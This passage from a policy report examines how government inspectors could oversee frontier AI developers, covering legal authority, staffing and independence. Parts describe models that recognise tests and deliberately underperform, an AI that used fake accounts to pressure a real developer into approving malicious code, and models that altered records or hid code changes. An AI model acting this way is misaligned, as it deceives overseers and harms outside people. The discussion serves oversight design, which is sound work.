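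A test of the finished model would have come after week eight, when the company planned to have it working on research. An annual audit might have found the restart months later, in a list of several hundred changes. The inspector caught it because she had a baseline from before the restart and could compare two sets of scores week by week. She needed originals for only a small part of the work and never needed a copy of the weights.

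### What an inspector could still miss

The imaginary inspector read 200 transcripts a week, but a frontier developer may produce many millions. A person who read one transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 4,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Anthropic says it first used a simple scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and then had Claude review those.

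Inspectors would have to use AI to review transcripts. They should be wary of using the company's model to check its own transcripts, because it may share the faults they are looking for. To estimate roughly how much the AI reviewer misses, they could mix in transcripts that contain known misbehaviour and count how many it catches.

Inspectors would also depend on the company to tell them what exists. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in this position can judge only whether the company's evidence supports its argument, not whether the company left other evidence out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the researchers did not change any conclusions.

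Random samples, complete lists and computing records all make it harder for a company to leave things out. They don't guarantee that nothing is missing, because the company builds the databases that the samples and lists come from. Omissions can also be accidental, as they apparently were when Anthropic's first search missed the records of the January break-in.

Employees can avoid leaving a record by talking in person. A developer could require them to use company accounts for all written discussion of work, as financial firms commonly do, but it can't record every in-person conversation. An inspector can reduce the problem by insisting on a written reason for each important decision and asking the people involved about it soon afterwards.

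The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, researchers at Google DeepMind describe tests of whether a model can work out its own situation and reason about how to get around oversight, two abilities it would need to deceive its developer. They argue that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be capable of such deception. The argument gives no reassurance about a model that passes, and it assumes that a model that fails was trying to pass. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on models that recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them.

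Experts can disagree about why a model behaved as it did even when they have the transcripts. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved or the models realised they were being tested.

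An inspector can partly get around the problem by studying the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. This is one of the strongest arguments for access to internal deployment logs. But those logs can also be misleading, as METR found at OpenAI. Researchers at Anthropic have collected other case studies, in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Inspectors should therefore check the logs against a second source that the model cannot edit, such as the network equipment's list of connections.

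## What law would let inspectors in?

As of December 2026, no US law gives government officials standing access to a frontier developer. The White House relies on voluntary promises. The most detailed bill in Congress would give private auditors a right of access. The European Union can demand documents and test a model when it has a reason to. If a US law went further, the Constitution would still limit when officials could inspect a business without a judge's approval.

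### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

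Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

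Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, which seems to overstate the similarity. Mascellino's account of the terms includes nothing like an employee's access, and a company could apparently comply by hiring an auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company provides.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. A company that lied about keeping its promises might face a claim for deceiving customers or investors, but winning that claim would not give an auditor access to the company. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

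The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House added some, as Stan reported. By 31 December, each company should hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit, and they have no deadline for finishing.

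Other White House measures are no more binding. An order in June created a 30-day window in which security agencies could examine the models best at hacking, but developers could decline to take part (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In October the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The warning may well lead to more reports, but it gives officials no right to see the logs behind them.

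### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to letting outsiders in by law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size.

A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would also need a government-licensed private verifier to assess continuously whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The verifier would examine the risks of internal use as well as release.

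The auditor and the verifier would have a right of access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably need. The company could make an auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copies or notes. It could impose security rules on a verifier only if the rules were narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on its access. Refusing access could cost the company up to $1 million a day. METR has none of these protections at Anthropic.

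Government officials would mostly get reports. Developers would have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had happened, and large developers would send a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could ask for a verifier's unredacted report and the material behind it, or order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or follow up an incident. An official who suspected that a grader was reading a model's reasoning could have the verifier look into it, but the bill's access clauses do not let her interview the engineer or open the settings herself.

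The rules for the annual audit are less clear. One clause entitles officials to a redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. Congress should specify that officials get the unredacted report, since Byrne's committee has shown how little outsiders can check without one.

Another weakness is the bill's computing threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capabilities, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider such improvements, but oddly it lets her only raise the threshold, not lower it.

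LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee. It had not become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Other bills and the Senate talks

Obernolte had published an earlier draft in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, which relays FedScoop's reporting, describes a similar system in which licensed private auditors would have full access to records and check developers twice a year. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, which the FRONTIER Act cut to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

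The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act would restrict states too, barring them from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. Its targets include laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the same source for these provisions, Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It is unclear whether a state could still send its own inspectors. If it could not, and Congress gave federal officials no right to enter, the bill would rule out government inspectors while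 it was in force.

In September, senators were negotiating a different approach, a "duty of care", which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described a role for the federal courts. Requesting proof is much weaker than having inspectors inside the company, because the company would assemble the proof itself.

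The talks had stalled by the end of September. The senators involved included Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the senators had not agreed on a bill and that the committee could act only in the short session after the November election.

A bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would involve the government directly, but in testing rather than supervision. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

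### Amodei's proposal for a law

Amodei's November outline lists embedded evaluators separately from testing and auditing. The other three principles are risk assessments, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower overall pace at the frontier. The law would require every frontier developer to do what Anthropic has done voluntarily. This goes further than the accord, and perhaps further than the FRONTIER Act, which gives verifiers what they "reasonably" need. The essay is an early outline, and the answers to many of the difficult questions will depend on the wording of a bill.

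The White House has shown little enthusiasm for the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The administration set dates for the voluntary accord a few days after Amodei's essay appeared, which suggests that it still prefers voluntary commitments to a statute.

Congress may be more receptive. In September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). He later said that Trump was "not really dug in" against them (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). But Thune spoke two months before Amodei's outline, and support for guardrails in general does not necessarily extend to embedded inspectors.

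### Laws already in force

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers now in force. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The office can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

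The Commission still has to justify each evaluation in a request that states its purpose and reasons, so its staff cannot follow a training run from week to week. Neither article gives them a right to enter the developer's offices. The Act also mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, and it is unclear how far it applies to models that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53 relies mostly on making developers publish information. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, large developers must post a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The plan must cover independent assessments, internal governance, the protection of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency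 Services, normally within 15 days, and periodically send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Neither state gives officials standing access to a developer's staff and systems. New York's new AI office would be a suitable place for that power, though, because it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and already employs examiners.

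The Defense Production Act of 1950 might let inspectors in without new legislation. The Act, which Congress renews for a few years at a time, has included a power to inspect companies' records and premises when this is needed to administer the Act. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order that made developers report very large training runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. However, Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence, and a developer would have a good argument that it does not authorise permanent safety inspectors.

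| Law or proposal | Who could look inside | What they could see | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems they reasonably need | Not passed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department testers | Models submitted before release | Not passed |
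| Amodei's outline | Outside evaluators | Roughly what an employee can see | No bill yet |
| EU AI Act | AI Office staff or appointed experts | Documents, the model and its source code, for a stated reason | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Published plans and reports to the state | In force |

### Inspection without a warrant

Even if Congress gave inspectors a right to enter, the Fourth Amendment would still apply, because its ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector because the inspector had no warrant. A statute allowed the inspection, but the Supreme Court sided with the owner.

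The Court also made the warrant easy to get. The agency did not need evidence that the business had broken any rule. It could instead show a judge that it had chosen the business under a general plan with neutral criteria. This standard would be simple to meet for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a plan could cover all of them.

Inspectors need no warrant at all in a "closely regulated" industry, because anyone who enters such a business knows that officials will inspect it. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court applied this exception to police who had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars. It set three conditions:

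- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work;
- the statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting when, where and what officials may inspect.

The limits on officials' choices conflict with supervision, which depends on discretion. A law could ease the conflict by listing the kinds of records inspectors may see, such as computing logs, reward designs and incident registers, and letting them choose freely among those records. Continuous inspection may even help, since a company that always has inspectors cannot complain that they arrived at an arbitrary time.

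It is harder to predict whether AI would count as closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It observed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

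A government lawyer could use that last point to argue for AI inspection, because agents that break into other companies' computers during a test pose a clearer risk than motels do. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court also rejected the idea that only old industries can qualify, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new and dangerous one. A developer could reply that Congress has regulated nuclear power heavily from the start and has barely regulated AI. The first frontier developer to refuse an inspector would have a reasonable chance of winning.

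A court could treat inspections as government searches even if private verifiers carried them out under a statutory right of access. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways conducted under federal rules as government searches.

### Trade secrets as property

Developers could also object that inspectors would learn secrets worth billions of dollars. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that using or disclosing them after promising confidentiality can be a taking for which the government owes compensation. The Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the law to allow wider use, because the company knew the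 terms and chose to register anyway.

The case matters little if an inspector reads a reward design and tells nobody outside the agency. It matters more if the inspector spreads good practice between developers, as Wills hoped, because a useful safety method may also be a commercial secret. If an inspector told a second company how the first one trains its monitoring models, the government could owe the first company a very large sum. The usual remedy is money, so the case is unlikely to stop inspections altogether. Congress should still state in advance what inspectors may share, as it did with pesticides, instead of promising complete secrecy and later withdrawing the promise.

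### Would a licence solve the problem?

A bank accepts examiners as a condition of its charter, the government's permission to operate. Wills would similarly make supervision a condition of training large models. The idea once had industry support. OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would owe $10,000 for each day it did any of these without filing and paying. The statement covers little more than the company's name, offices, owners and contacts. It would help the government know whom to inspect, but it would not make the industry closely regulated. In *Patel*, the Court held that general rules like the licence requirement for Los Angeles hotels were not enough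 for that, because otherwise almost any business would qualify.

A licence with detailed safety rules, required records and regular inspections would have a much better chance. The comparison with banks would still be imperfect. Federal examiners have inspected national banks since the 1860s, and a bank's charter brings valuable benefits, including access to federal deposit insurance, whereas an AI developer would only get permission to continue what it already does. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could make farmers give up their property rights. It distinguished raisins from pesticides, which are dangerous. Frontier models seem closer to pesticides, but after *Horne* it is risky to assume that a licence would defeat every objection.

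A careful statute would therefore work even if the courts refused to exempt AI from the warrant rule. It could let a company ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before the company faces a penalty for refusing, as the Court suggested in *Patel*. Officials could still get a warrant in advance if they feared that the company would destroy records.

In the imaginary eight-week training run, the inspector asked in week four to see the grader's settings. Under a law of this kind, the company might have one day to object and the judge three days to decide. Until the judge ruled, the company would have to preserve the settings, and no fines would build up. The inspector would lose at most four days and would still see the settings about a month before the company planned to use the model for research. Most requests would probably never reach a judge, since the Court in *Barlow's* expected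 most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant.

Courts have less experience with continuous access. Administrative warrants usually cover one inspection over a short period, and it is uncertain whether a judge could approve a year of ongoing access to a company's systems. Congress could reduce the legal risk by separating routine data from deeper examinations. Companies would send the routine data every week under a standing reporting rule, and a judge could review each deeper examination individually.

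## Who would the inspectors be?

Five AI developers signed the White House accord in September, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. If each of the five had a team of 15 to 20 inspectors, close to what the New York Fed used for a typical large company in 2014, the government would need 75 to 100 people. With a sixth developer, it could need up to 120. If inspectors stayed for three years on average, the government would have to find and train 25 to 40 new ones every year.

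Those are small numbers for a government. But the inspectors would have to understand a grader's settings and know when to doubt a researcher's explanation, and many of the people who can do that already work for the developers.

### What a team would cost

IFP, a think tank, has estimated the cost of expanding CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, or about $350,000 per person with overheads. At that rate, 75 to 120 inspectors would cost $26 million to $42 million a year. IFP's allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing would raise the total to roughly $34 million to $55 million.

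Developers could easily afford this. It would cost each company $7 million to $9 million, less than 0.2% of the $5 billion in revenue that would make a developer very large under the FRONTIER Act. The spending would be an enormous increase for CAISSI, which gets only $10 million a year from Congress.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISSI in the 2027 budget year, according to IFP. Even the smallest inspection force would cost more than that, and the money also has to cover the testing CAISSI already does.

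### The people governments have now

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than three times CAISSI's staff and almost six times its funding, even after a temporary loan had raised CAISSI's budget to about $15 million. The EU's AI Office is similar in size to the British institute, but many of its employees work on other subjects, such as research funding.

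| Body | Staff | Yearly funding | Technical pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million from Congress | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary scale |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | About $80 million | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, including non-technical staff | Part of the Commission's budget | Mostly standard EU scales |

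None of CAISSI's six teams is hiring, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, a page that its parent agency, NIST, updated on 30 September. CAISSI employs only US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. It does have an office in San Francisco, close to several developers.

Jobs at the centre have not been very secure either. In February 2025, when the Trump administration was dismissing recently hired employees across the government, most of the centre's staff were still on probation, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). That October the Commerce Department laid off hundreds of people, some of them at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. A researcher considering leaving a developer for government would have good reason to worry about job security.

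Pay is the more obvious problem, because no government will match what frontier developers offer. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

Britain's experience suggests that a government does not have to. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for technical staff lists a top salary of £145,000, almost exactly the American ceiling. Nearly half of that is a "technical allowance" on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. The institute has still grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, the British science and technology department, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

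Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the comparison slightly favors the British. The institute also offers things an inspectorate might not, such as early access to new models for research and the chance to publish. An inspector who spends three years reading a developer's secrets and can't discuss them may find it harder to get another job. But the institute has hired about as many technical people as a full American inspection force would need, so pay alone does not explain why CAISI is so small.

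### How bank regulators pay their staff

American bank regulators set pay outside the ordinary civil-service scale. Congress lets the OCC set its own salaries, and a 1989 law, passed during the savings and loan crisis, requires the financial regulators to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The regional Reserve Banks hire examiners outside the civil service altogether. Examiners still earn less than many of the bankers they supervise, but the gap is small enough for supervision to be a normal career.

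Fees make these salaries possible, and the OCC can spend them without asking Congress. The NRC also recovers nearly all of its costs from the nuclear industry, but Congress still decides how much it may spend. The OCC's arrangement would suit AI inspectors better, because a new agency that annoys powerful companies is vulnerable to budget cuts.

Congress would have to pass a law to allow either. Only five or six companies would pay, so the law should also base the fees on the cost of inspection and require that cost to be divided again among the companies whenever one joins or leaves the frontier. Otherwise a merger between two developers could cut the agency's income by a fifth.

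The bill that has advanced furthest for CAISSI, which the House science committee unanimously approved in June 2026, would do much less. It would authorise $20 million a year and limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the money insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

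Without a new law, the government could use special categories of federal job to pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary federal pay ceiling. NIST could also move money to CAISI from its other laboratories. These measures might produce a good team for one or two companies, but probably not for five.

### Leicht's case for private evaluators

Leicht would avoid most of this by giving the job to private organisations. People from a group like METR would work permanently inside each developer, read its internal chat and logs, talk to its executives, and investigate incidents. They couldn't order the developer to do anything, but they could call someone in government who could intervene.

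The first argument for using existing evaluators is that the government lacks the people. Evaluators already do this work well, and Leicht thinks they can hire faster than an agency. That is true today, but evaluators are short of people too. METR has about 35 employees, fewer than half as many as the smallest inspection force. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job and thinks Apollo Research is getting there, but admits that a government shouldn't depend on one organisation. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so additional evaluators will also have other customers.

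Leicht's second reason is political. The White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department all want some control of AI policy. If the government builds a team in one of them and another takes charge of AI policy, the team's expertise may go to waste. Private evaluators could work for whichever one is in charge.

In 2026, the administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. A law that clearly gave one agency the job would solve the problem better, but until Congress passes one, the episode is a good reason to keep some expertise outside government.

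Third, evaluators already know the developers' culture and can tell when an engineer is joking. Leicht predicts that a chat channel would go quiet if officials joined it. That may well happen at first, but employees may talk freely to METR partly because it cannot give orders. Once they know that METR's staff can contact the White House directly, they might become as careful around them as around officials.

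The last reason is one of principle. Leicht believes embedding is necessary but too intrusive for the government to do directly, and he does not want political officials involved in the daily work of private companies, as they are in China. He calls this a libertarian impulse. Private evaluators would put a layer between the government's chain of command and the people with deep access to some of the country's most important companies.

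This fear is worth taking seriously, because an official who can read a developer's internal messages could use them for purposes unrelated to safety. But American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked inside private companies for decades without becoming political officers. They are mostly career staff, and the law limits what they may do with what they learn. Leicht's plan could leave little separation between inspection and politics, because until Congress acts, he would rely on White House officials phoning a developer or its evaluators to ask for what they want. He would prefer a law but doubts that one will come in time.

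*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the evaluators too close to the leading companies. Leicht accepts that they could be captured and suggests rotating them between companies. He also concedes that somebody in government would have to oversee them, so even his plan needs some officials with technical skills.

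### Which audits should be public?

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, proposed a larger role for officials. It compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts, to see when governments did the audits themselves and when they left them to private firms.

From these cases they derived a test with two main questions. The first is how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard a company's claims are to verify, and how sensitive the information is. If the audit is critical, a public body should do it or appoint the auditor. The second question is who has the necessary people or could get them efficiently. Private firms are a better choice when there are a great many audits and the auditors don't need sensitive information,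 as in radio equipment testing.

Stein and colleagues then applied the test to advanced AI:

- Officials should take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, such as threats to national security, and that need sensitive information or access to the model's inner workings.
- Private auditors could do most checks of governance and security, and tests that need only the model's answers. A public body would accredit the auditors and penalise poor work.

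They estimated that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this, with up to a dozen auditors examining a single threat. They called this a rough first estimate, scaled from other US regulators to an AI industry worth $25 billion. It covers more kinds of work than an embedded team would do, but it suggests that 120 inspectors would not be excessive.

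The paper describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. For example, it rates aircraft certification as having high public involvement, but Boeing's own employees did much of the assessment of MCAS. The proposal to leave governance checks to private firms also looks doubtful after the case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where the NRC overlooked how the company was managed.

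Stein's group would also accept private auditors for critical work if the government appointed them, so it disagrees with Leicht less than it seems to. Auditors want to be hired again, which gives them a reason to be lenient when the company chooses them and thorough when the government does. The government could therefore hire METR or Apollo Research to examine a developer and get much of the independence of a public inspector. Leicht suggests several ways to do this, from ordinary contracts to turning some evaluators into federally funded research centres, which are privately run but work mainly for the government.

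### Letting the industry organise it

The US government already relies on a private body to supervise stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) examines brokers, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve most of its rules. According to Leicht, the Treasury has discussed something similar for AI.

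An AI version could pay well and start quickly, but its small membership would be a problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so no single broker can control it. A body with five or six members would struggle to adopt a rule that two or three of them strongly opposed, and it could not credibly threaten to expel OpenAI. Leicht reports that many observers expect such a body either never to exist or to be fairly ineffective. He still thinks it could be useful for agreeing on standards and designating evaluators to check compliance.

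Another approach is to license several private verification organisations and let them compete. The FRONTIER Act would do this nationally, and Leicht notes that a few states, including California, have adopted versions of it. Competition could produce better methods than one agency would. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and decide which auditor examines which company. Garcia and Siegel Singh, who wrote the paper, prefer this to direct inspection partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Having a neutral body assign auditors is a good idea, and Congress could add it to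 the FRONTIER Act. However, the fees would be optional, so the developers that most need an audit could decline to pay.

None of these private bodies could fully replace government inspectors. Someone has to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to stop a training run, and a private firm should not make that decision on the public's behalf. An official who has never worked inside the AI developer would have to rely entirely on the evaluator's account to make that decision.

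### A mixed team

The best inspection team would probably have government employees in charge and private evaluators under contract. The employees would decide what to examine, write the findings and stay long enough to get to know the company. The evaluators would help design and run the tests.

An imaginary team of 16 might consist of:

- four experienced examiners, perhaps from bank or nuclear regulators, who know how to plan an inspection and question executives;
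- five machine-learning engineers;
- three computer security specialists;
- two software engineers to build tools for searching the company's records;
- two contracted evaluators.

Three-quarters of this team would be technical staff, a share close to that of the Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, where Stein and colleagues found that more than 70% were specialists. Experts in biological weapons could work across all the developers, as the New York Fed's risk specialists once worked across banks. Stein and colleagues suggest that senior people from the AI company might join a public team for complex tests. They should explain how the systems work, but it would be unwise to let them judge the results, because Boeing employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf before its two fatal crashes.

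Secondments, or loans of staff, could fill some of these places quickly. A federal law lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. Bank regulators could lend a few examiners. Secondments are less suitable for the core of the team, because someone on loan for a year would leave just as they were beginning to understand the company, and might hesitate to criticise a developer that their university works with. IFP regards loans as a stopgap that could not sustain even a small version of CAISSI.

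### Inspectors who use AI

AI tools would let a small team search far more of a developer's logs than people could read, but they cost money that existing budgets hardly allow for. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model use for its summer investigation of a single incident. IFP's computing allowance would give 75 to 120 inspectors about $2.3 million to $3.7 million a year, enough for only six to nine investigations on that scale across the whole industry. IFP set that allowance for a testing centre, so it would be a mistake to use it for an inspectorate. A realistic budget for embedded inspectors would need to be higher than the $34 million to $55 million estimated above.

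Each developer could supply its own model for free, as OpenAI did. The inspectors would then depend on the company for their most important tool, and the model might miss its own faults when reviewing its transcripts. A rival's model would be less likely to share those faults, but the inspectors would have to run it on computers that sent nothing back to the rival. A model that anyone can download avoids both problems, though it may be less capable and miss more.

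Inspectors could reasonably have two models from different developers review the transcripts, then read those on which the models disagree. They should also read a random sample of those that both models passed, because an agent that can fake its own records might also learn to write them to reassure an AI reader. The models would save a great deal of reading, but a team would still need engineers who can recognise a suspicious transcript without help.

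## How could inspectors stay independent?

Inspectors at a frontier developer could come under pressure from the company and from the government that employs them. The company could offer them well-paid jobs or persuade them of its own importance. The government might want inspectors to go easy on a friendly company, or to find something wrong at one that has annoyed the president. Some protections reduce both kinds of pressure, but others reduce one and increase the other.

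### Future jobs and shared beliefs

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review of the OCC, describes two ways a bank can capture its examiners. One is the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulator and industry, which may discourage examiners from challenging a bank that could hire them. The other is "cultural capture", in which examiners come to share the bankers' values or become reluctant to spoil a good relationship. Cultural capture can be harder for examiners to recognize in themselves than a conflict of interest over a future job, because they may sincerely believe they are being fair.

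The revolving door is easier to measure. From 2015 to 2017, 610 people left the OCC for reasons other than retirement, and 86 departing employees reported that they were going to a bank, a savings institution or a holding company. Of these 86, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank's officials, including chief executives. When examiners leave for a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to check their past work for favouritism. The OCC did 16 of these checks, and one found possible ethics violations. GAO found three other cases where the employee had recently worked on the bank but no check was done. Another federal bank regulator, the FDIC, had no process to find out where its departing examiners went, according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

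These figures show that banks often recruit examiners, but not that examiners do banks favours. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied state and federal examiners who took turns examining the same banks. The federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often. The economists tested whether hopes of a banking job made state examiners more lenient, and found no support for this.

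Evidence of a shared outlook comes mostly from the New York Fed. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to study what had gone wrong before the financial crisis. Beim reported that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and were less forceful as a result. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior Fed officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused, according to a ProPublica investigation reprinted as PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

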